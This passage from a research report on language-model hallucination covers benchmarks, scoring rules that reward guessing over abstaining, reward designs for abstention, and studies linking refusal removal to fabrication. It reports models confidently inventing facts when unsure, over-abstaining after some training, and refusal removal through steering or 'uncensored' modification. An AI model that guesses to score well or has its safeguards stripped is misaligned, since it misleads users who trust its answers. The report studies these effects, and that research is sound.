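| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 67% | 62% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33% | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 82% | 76% | 0% |
| OLMo 7B | 62% | 95% | 75% | 66% |

Llama-2 7B made more unsupported claims in biographies than Mixtral, but it never accepted an impossible meeting, while Mixtral accepted about a third of them. Llama-2 may not have had better information about when people lived. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that developers trained the Llama and GPT models to decline more often, and a model trained that way can reject a false meeting without having either person's dates. The researchers' automatic judge for this task matched manual checks only 83% of the time, so small differences in the last column mean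 little.

HALoGEN's figures for yes-or-no questions also need careful interpretation. GPT-4 had a hallucination score of 86% on the questions that asked for a justification, such as whether 7411 is prime. The right answer was always yes for the prime numbers and always no for the other questions of this kind, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer could have a very high error rate.

### Law, medicine and citations

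*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside coding, a judging system searched the web for each cited source and read it. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For coding, the researchers instead counted replies that contained at least one made-up package, function or installation command.

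The table shows hallucination rates for models from late 2025.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
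| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% |

The much higher hallucination rates for medicine than for law in the table do not show that these models know less medicine, because a true medical claim counts as a hallucination if the cited guideline does not contain it. The legal questions also include bar exam problems, such as whether a witness may repeat what a mechanic told him, and many of these can be answered with a general rule. For Opus 4.5, web search almost removed the differences between subjects, which suggests that the differences came largely from how hard it is to recall what particular documents contain.

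The research questions show the same difficulty more directly. Without web search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims cited a source that failed the check, and 83.9% were not supported by the source they cited. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings usually appear only in the papers themselves. A model may therefore name a real book about Napoleonic surgery and invent its contents.

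### Subject or rarity

Fan and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the subject matters in itself. They wrote 350 short questions about arts, geography, history, research and science. In arts and research, half the questions were about obscure but real works, such as paintings by little-known artists in local galleries, and half were about invented works. They saw no clear difference between subjects, but models gave more wrong answers about the obscure works and abstained more often on the invented ones.

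Their explanation is that a model has learned a little about an obscure work and nothing about an invented one. That little may be enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. If so, asking about a minor surgeon in the Waterloo records could be riskier than asking about a surgeon the novelist made up.

With only 50 questions in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference between subjects. If half the answers in a group are wrong, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Even so, the result supports the idea that some subjects produce more invented facts largely because they contain more rare facts.

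*LLMpedia* (2026) is evidence that rarer subjects don't always bring more false claims. The study used GPT-5-mini to write an encyclopaedia of about a million articles, starting with well-documented subjects and moving to more obscure ones. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims one step from the starting point, but only 56% six steps away. The share that nobody could verify rose from 4% to 43%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%.

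The researchers conclude that the model had learned more facts than the checks could confirm. They found usable web evidence for 311 subjects missing from Wikipedia, and 98.3% of the claims this evidence could settle were true. But the claims that remained unverified may well be less accurate. The model could also select which facts to include. It could leave out a surgeon's birthday it had not learned, while a direct question would have forced it to answer or abstain. A writer who asks for a general sketch of an obscure person may therefore get fewer false claims than one who asks for exact dates.

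### Why models rank differently from subject to subject

Jackson and colleagues found that models from three laboratories led the six domains in the first version of AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

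Those rankings are from November 2025, and none of the three domain leaders is now among the top three overall. Artificial Analysis's results page for version 1.1 still compares models by domain, colouring scores from red (lowest) to green (highest). It scales each domain separately, so the colours show which models do well in law but not whether law is harder than medicine.

A domain ranking also mixes knowledge with guessing. If K is the knowledge gap in a domain and g is the guess rate, the index is:

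index = 100 × [1 − K × (1 + g)]

Two models can therefore change places even if they know exactly as much as each other. In this made-up example, both have the same knowledge gap in each subject:

| Model and subject | Knowledge gap | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, history | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Model B, history | 40% | 80% | 32% | 28 |
| Model A, law | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10 |
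| Model B, law | 60% | 20% | 12% | 28 |

Model A ranks above Model B in history but below it in law, entirely because B often guesses about history and rarely about law. B's developer might have trained it to be careful with legal questions. A novelist could not tell from the history index alone whether B lacks historical knowledge or abstains too little.

Real models can differ this much in how often they guess. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested whether models could correctly describe people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both succeeded on 38.8% of the questions, but Llama gave wrong descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%. Their guess rates were therefore about 49% and 96%. These figures cover the whole test, so they don't show how guess rates change with the subject.

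Models also differ in what they know, partly because they are pretrained on different mixes of text. If a developer adds a large archive of military memoirs, facts that appeared once may appear several times, and some missing facts will appear for the first time. The model's knowledge gap in Napoleonic history should shrink, while its gap in contract law stays much the same. But most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely trace a model's lead in a subject to the text it learned from.

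Another reason is the model's cut-off date, when its developer stopped collecting training text. It matters most for subjects that change, such as recent court cases, software versions and the lives of living people. It matters much less for a novel set in 1815, though new research can still change what historians believe. Cut-off dates probably had little effect on results on the first version of AA-Omniscience, because Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became available in 2025.

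The language of the sources also matters. A fact about a Dutch field hospital may appear in many Dutch documents but only one English one, so a model trained mostly on English text may miss it. *FactNet* (2026) asked models in English about 2,000 facts from three groups of languages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined to answer 2.1% of the questions in one group and 3.5% in another. It answered almost every question in all three groups, so where it knew fewer facts, most of the additional gaps would have led to wrong answers rather than refusals.

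### History, real people and fictional worlds

Ravichander, Fan and their colleagues tested general-purpose models, so their results are only indirect evidence about how fiction-tuned models perform in different subjects.

It is hard to find a separate error rate for history, even for general models. AA-Omniscience combines the humanities and social sciences in one domain score. HALoGEN's task about impossible meetings tests whether a model answers as if a false premise were true, not whether it can correctly state when a battle took place or what surgeons carried. Fan and colleagues asked 50 history questions, but these were about extremely obscure or invented facts. None of these results gives an error rate for ordinary period detail, such as whether a field surgeon in 1815 could have used ether.

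More evidence exists for real people. HALoGEN's biographies show large differences between models, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem explains why models have difficulty with the birthdays of little-known people. The kind of fact also matters. *FactNet* compared dates, relationships, quantities and places, and GPT-4o made the most mistakes on dates and relationships. Historical novelists need both because they often have to know who was related to whom and who was still alive.

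The canon of a fictional world is what its published books, films or episodes establish. A model fabricates when it presents a false statement about canon as something the published work contains, because the work is real even though its characters are not. If the user asks for a sequel in which a dead character has survived, the change is an invention the user requested.

Most details of a canon are arbitrary choices by its author. Readers repeat the main plot of a famous series in reviews and discussions, but a minor character's birthday may appear in only one chapter. In fan fiction, two characters who never meet in the original may also be married. A model trained on both could give the fan's version as canon, much as it might repeat a conspiracy theory from its training data.

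AA-Omniscience avoids trivia, and neither HALoGEN nor HalluHard has a task on fictional canon, but a closed-book test would suit the subject. The grading instructions for the first version of AA-Omniscience include an example about the episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which Derek and Meredith legally marry. A developer could ask similar questions about major and minor characters in the same series and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The questions would have to specify the published version so that a model could not mistake them for requests to invent.

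## Why training teaches models to guess

Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, two of OpenAI's small models gave almost the same number of right answers, but one made nearly three times as many errors as the other. Kalai and colleagues published these figures on OpenAI's website with their 2025 paper, and the difference in guessing is calculated from them.

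| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

The two models' knowledge gaps are 78% and 76%, so nearly all the difference in their errors comes from guessing. A leaderboard that ranked models only by right answers would put o4-mini, the older model, slightly ahead.

In a later experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told both models to make their best guess when unsure. Without that instruction, the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, had answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. With it, the model answered 21.8% correctly, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and 76.7% incorrectly. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining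 on questions it could not answer.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model with no information about 3,650 people's birthdays can expect about ten points if it guesses a date for each person, and the roughly 3,640 wrong answers don't lower its score.

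This argument doesn't depend on how the model works. A model with a search tool faces the same choice whenever its search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair software. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. A model that admits it doesn't know could therefore score lower than one that invents facts.

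Tests affect a model through its developers, who use the scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version to release. A method that makes a model more cautious can lower its scores and so look like a step backwards.

To demonstrate this, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The first answer stood unless they disagreed, in which case the reply became "I don't know". The wrong-answer shares and guess rates below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point or more.

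| Model | Right | Wrong | Guess rate | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy by seven points. All four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that counted only right answers.

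### A penalty for wrong answers

A test can make abstention worthwhile by subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is:

p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold t, the tester sets t equal to L / (1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

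L = t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would score 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so it should answer. The table gives the average score for answering at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty | Model 60% sure | Model 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
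| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint. The 2026 version has 3.)

A tester can create the same incentive by awarding t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% sure would earn 0.75 points by abstaining and an average of 0.6 by answering.

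Earlier versions of the American SAT used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers use them. They want each question to state the penalty, because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the use. A novelist might accept a 60% chance of being right about the buttons on a surgeon's coat but want 90% for a date in the afterword. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to the main tests that developers already compete on, since a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing.

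The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience's index corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, but the instructions to the model don't include that figure. A model that answered only when it was 80% sure would follow the instructions and still score lower than it could, because it would skip questions it would probably get right.

### How the reward reaches the weights

Reinforcement learning can build the same incentive directly into a model. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers one question several times and the training program scores each reply. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

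*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that built SAFE) compared two ways of scoring the replies. The two-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward is the same except that it gives 0 for an abstention. The table shows the advantages for two made-up groups of four replies.

| Group of replies | Reply | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
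|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | Right | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | Abstention | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Three wrong, one abstention | Wrong | 0 | −0.6 |
| Three wrong, one abstention | Abstention | 0 | +1.7 |

Under the two-valued reward, an abstention has a negative advantage if any other reply in the group is right, and zero advantage otherwise. Training therefore never directly encourages the model to abstain, and discourages it from abstaining on every question it sometimes gets right. The same weights produce the replies to all questions, so the tendency to answer can spread to questions the model always gets wrong. The three-valued reward encourages abstention on questions where all the model's answers are wrong.

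Wei and colleagues tested both rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on four. These are the average results when the model had no documents to consult. The abstentions and guess rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
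| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

The two reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model and used the same questions. They ended with similar knowledge gaps, 63% and 69%, but one model guessed every time it lacked the answer and the other did so less than a third of the time. This is good evidence that the reward alone can produce a large difference in guess rate. Caution reduced right answers more in a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the three-valued reward lowered wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

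The reward for abstaining gives fairly smooth control over how readily a model guesses. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + a) / 2. On a set of questions with supporting documents, Wei and colleagues set a to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. Right answers fell only slightly at first, from 57.7% to 56.6%, then dropped to 50.5%.

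*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

### When abstention training fails

A model can also learn to abstain too much. Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to any training question it failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them. Their model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

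According to *KARL* (2026), the three-valued reward can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of such collapses and describes it as "the dynamical caveat" to the proposals by Kalai and colleagues. Training may therefore never produce the behaviour that a scoring rule favours.

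Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. In a method called RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward, in which c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and −0.01 if it states 10%. The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores an average of 0.36 and stating 100% scores an average of 0.20.

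The reward's exact formula affects what the model learns. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared this squared reward with a logarithmic one on a toy task. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time and state zero confidence in it. It was almost perfectly calibrated but never right. With the squared reward, it was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by about two percentage points on average.

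Someone still has to decide how to use a confidence figure. Developers would prefer a model that answers or abstains according to a threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a version of this idea to mathematics problems, with the threshold t and the penalty t / (1 − t) written into each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that this version did not teach models to behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new training method to fix this.

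### Why laboratories differ

The scoring argument explains why guessing is common better than it explains why some companies' models guess more than others. Developers compete on many of the same tests, yet the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested guessed at rates ranging from about 48% to 97%. The researchers used each model's default settings and warn that this was not a controlled comparison, but a gap this large probably reflects differences in training.

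Those differences could include the rewards, the fine-tuning examples and the value each company places on caution. Experiments by Wei and colleagues show that changing the reward can move a small model's guess rate by 70 points. Outsiders can't check whether rewards caused the gap between, say, Claude and Gemini, because the companies have not published enough about their training.

Size doesn't explain the differences well, because the larger open models in AA-Omniscience tended to answer more questions correctly but didn't consistently guess less. Jackson and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model, scored better on the index than some models of similar or greater size. General ability was an even poorer guide, since it did not reliably predict knowledge or guess rate. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests but scored poorly on the index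 because they guessed so often.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason why a small model might guess less than a large one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can safely answer "I don't know" to every question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate which of its answers are reliable. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models guessed more about obscure works than about invented ones.

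Developers can also reduce guessing while the old tests, which encourage it, remain in use. GPT-5-mini guessed far less than o4-mini, and GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether new scoring would be enough

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal by adding the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question. Telling the four leading models that they would lose one point for an error raised their net scores, with GPT-5's going from 5 to 18 points and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The safeguard of answering twice now improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Under these rules, a developer would have a reason to adopt the safeguard.

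The same experiment shows the limits of stating a penalty. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

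The threshold rule works only if a model can judge its own chance of being right, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out. If a model is wrongly 95% sure that surgeons used ether at Waterloo, a nine-point penalty won't stop it from saying so. New scoring would have to change training as well as prompts to make the model's confidence more accurate.

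The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* raises a related objection about unfamiliar questions. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son, because the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is simply the father, but models that have learned the usual version may give a surprising answer, such as a second mother. If a model doesn't detect that it has misunderstood a question, it can't abstain. The reviewer doubts that hallucinations will fall meaningfully until researchers solve this problem. The fall in errors that Wei and colleagues measured suggests that this is too pessimistic for simple factual questions, though it may be right about riddles like this one.

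The Algorithmic Bridge also asks why companies would adopt tests that make their products look worse, which the mathematics can't explain. One reader called the paper "a giant cope" that blames the tests for a fault in the technology. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. But the paper blames tests only in part, since its first half traces errors to pretraining.

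Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states its confidence threshold is less realistic than one that doesn't. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no place for useful replies in between, such as "probably in the 1840s", and counts a small slip the same as a dangerous error.

Fiction is even harder to score. Kalai and colleagues say that training after pretraining should stop a model from stating confident falsehoods, except where they are appropriate, as in fiction. A reward for accuracy would therefore have to avoid penalizing invention that the user asked for. A developer could apply the penalty only to direct factual questions, but none of these experiments tested whether caution learned that way would stop a model from putting the ether in a scene, and none used a fiction-tuned model.

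## What lowering refusals does to factual answers

A novelist may ask a model for a scene in which a man poisons his wife, and then ask when chemists first learned to detect arsenic in a body. The model refuses if it won't write the scene because of its content, and abstains if it answers that it doesn't know the date. Fiction services want few refusals, because crime and war are ordinary material for novels, but they have no reason to want fewer abstentions. If training a model to refuse less also makes it less likely to abstain, users get fewer refused scenes but more invented facts. The relevant experiments used other kinds of models, so applying their results to fiction-tuned models is an inference.

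The terms "refusal" and "abstention" overlap in the literature. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, treat declining for reasons of policy, safety or copyright as separate from abstention. They count a reply as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking how much a dog weighs before working out its dose of medicine. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, use "refusal rate" for how often a model says "I don't know", which this report calls abstention.

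### Lost abstentions and lost refusals

In a made-up example, a model can't correctly answer 60% of a set of history questions. It abstains on half of those and guesses on the rest. Its developer then trains it to refuse less. The training doesn't change how many questions the model can answer correctly, but it now abstains on only a tenth of the questions it can't answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
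|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| After | 40% | 54% | 6% | 90% |

Wrong answers rise from 30% to 54% of all questions, and from 43% to 57% of the answers given. In a subject where the knowledge gap is 20%, the same change in guess rate would raise wrong answers from 10% to 18% of all questions, an increase of 8 percentage points instead of 24. When a model abstains less in every subject, it therefore adds the most wrong answers in the subjects it knows least.

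Lowering refusals can also add wrong answers without making the model less likely to respond "I don't know." Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 factual questions about Victorian poisons. Once it stops refusing, it answers eight of those 20 correctly and six wrongly, and responds "I don't know" to the other six. A test that counted refusals and "I don't know" responses together would make this change look like a loss of caution.

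### How a familiar name can switch off abstention

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to answer a question or decline. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found that the model declines by default, because one group of features is active for any question and pushes the model to say that it has too little information.

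When a question names something the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features become active and suppress the default, so the model answers. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the default stays in place. When the researchers activated those "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed quite consistently that he plays chess.

Errors occur when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to answer once researchers strongly damped the familiar-name features. A model might likewise answer confidently when asked which horse Larrey rode at Waterloo, because it recognises the surgeon's name. The mechanism would also explain why models in the experiment by Fan and colleagues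 guessed more about obscure real works than about invented ones.

This is one reason guess rates could differ between subjects. Recognising a famous name is a good sign that a model knows the details if they are well recorded, but a poor one if they are rare. Military history and the minor facts of a fictional canon probably often combine famous names with rare details. But the evidence comes from a few short prompts in one model, and Anthropic says that even on those prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

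The researchers traced refusals of dangerous requests in the same model to features that respond to harmful requests, so these refusals and admissions of ignorance have at least partly different triggers. But both typically begin with "I apologize", so a developer who trained a model against every reply with that opening would discourage both. Anthropic didn't test this, but a fiction-tuned model could plausibly lose both behaviours this way.

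### Making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied the connection in the other direction. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to make its answers more truthful, and checked how this affected its refusals. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and refusals with a set of harmful requests.

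| Strength of the adjustment | Score on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Weak adjustments had little effect, while strong ones improved truthfulness but removed most refusals. The researchers attribute this trade-off to attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, so damping them reduced both.

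Refusals fell as truthfulness rose in the experiment, so it is not evidence that a model which refuses less will fabricate more. It also doesn't show that removing refusals would make a model more truthful, because the researchers set out to change truthfulness and the loss of refusals was a side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues obscure this in their conclusion, where they say that suppressing refusal-related information reduces truthfulness and increases hallucinations.

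Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a fiction service. They gave the same model further training in several ways, some of which badly weakened its refusals, and scored each version on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. The original model answered 0.8% of harmful requests and scored 34.8%. One version answered 86% of them and scored 34.5%, and another answered 55% and scored 34.0%. Two versions that kept most of their refusals scored only about 27%. The version trained with the researchers' own method, which protected the features involved in refusal, answered 4% of harmful requests and scored 37.8%.

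These models refused far less often, but their ability to pick out true statements barely changed. However, a multiple-choice test doesn't let a model answer "I don't know", so the scores don't measure abstention. Mahmoud and colleagues also count a false answer as a hallucination only when the model had access to the right one, which leaves out guesses about facts it never learned.

Their example of a truthful reply shows the risk in those guesses. When asked about race and crime, the original model refuses and gives no statistics, while the more truthful version gives crime rates for six groups, including 3,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,444.9 per 100,000 people. The researchers describe this as factual context, but the repeated digits make the figures look invented.

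### A general tendency to comply

Results from Tsinghua University suggest the opposite. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six open models for neurons (a model's smallest computing units) whose activity predicts a false answer. Using fewer than one in a thousand neurons, they could tell true from false answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% using the same number of random neurons.

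When the researchers made these neurons more active, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Making the neurons less active generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. If they are right, training a model to comply more readily with requests for dark fiction could also make it more likely to guess.

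The effect wasn't uniform, and in some models compliance fell at intermediate settings. A later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker effects on factual answers. It repeated the search in two small Google models, with stricter rules for labelling answers as true or false. The neurons it found again predicted false answers, but switching them off lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other.

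That fall is hard to interpret. The researchers' scoring program marked explicit refusals as incorrect, so accuracy would fall if the models abstained more, as Gao and colleagues' theory predicts, or if they made more mistakes. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy. Of the 22 neurons selected in one model, 19 closely tracked neurons that the search had not selected, so they are unlikely to be the only source of the behaviour. Cavus and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, so the proposed link between fabrication and refusal remains unconfirmed.

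Gao's and Mahmoud's results need not contradict each other. The two groups altered different parts of different models, and a change that helps a model prefer a true answer over a misconception may have little effect on whether it answers at all. The two results make it unlikely that refusals and fabrication always rise or fall together.

### Several kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models decline different requests in the same way by comparing internal activity across 11 groups of requests, some harmful and others incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. In one model, the patterns for most pairs of groups had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled replies to incomplete or unsupported requests.

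When the researchers suppressed safety refusals in three small models, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported, or that treated the model as a person. Targeting all 11 groups together suppressed every kind of refusal. The researchers also found some features common to many groups and others specific to one. Strengthening the pattern for any single group made the models decline more requests in general, including harmless ones.

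Refusal and abstention therefore seem to share some mechanisms, but not all. Removing refusals seems to reduce abstention, but need not eliminate it. How much abstention survives probably depends on how narrowly the developer targets the change. However, Joad and colleagues didn't include ordinary factual questions that a model can't answer, and a model may treat an incomplete request differently from a question about a surgeon it has no information about.

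### Models without refusals

Some developers modify open models to refuse very little and publish them as "uncensored" versions. In the draft paper *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026), an independent researcher, compared a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba with an uncensored version of each. The models made 21,600 forecasts of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The originals never refused this task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of removing refusals.

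Each forecast included a sentence in which the model had to criticise its own decision. In these sentences, the uncensored versions used fewer words of uncertainty (down from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen) but more words of concession, such as "although". Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models forecast better than chance, so Qwen's extra confidence was unwarranted.

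Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words after collecting the main data, and calls that result exploratory. The study also includes no factual questions, so it doesn't measure fabrication. If the same change in wording appeared in factual answers, "probably in the 1840s" might become "in the 1840s". A wrong date would then be harder to spot, even if the model made no more errors than before.

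### Abstention lost in reasoning training

Abstention can also fall when a developer isn't trying to change refusals. Many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. Song and colleagues trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then gave them problems that had no answer because a necessary fact was missing.

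In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the solver has to work out which one from the average of the rest. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

For unanswerable questions, the knowledge gap is 100% and the guess rate equals the share of wrong answers. Before training that rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it said so to 8%, so its guess rate rose from about 70% to 92%.

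The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to those. The model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens live, it abstained on 99%, up from 9% after the ordinary training. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85% instead of 90%. A smaller model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and abstained reliably only when the share was 30%.

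The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so it didn't test whether the trained model also abstains on factual questions it could answer correctly, such as the date of the Battle of Waterloo.

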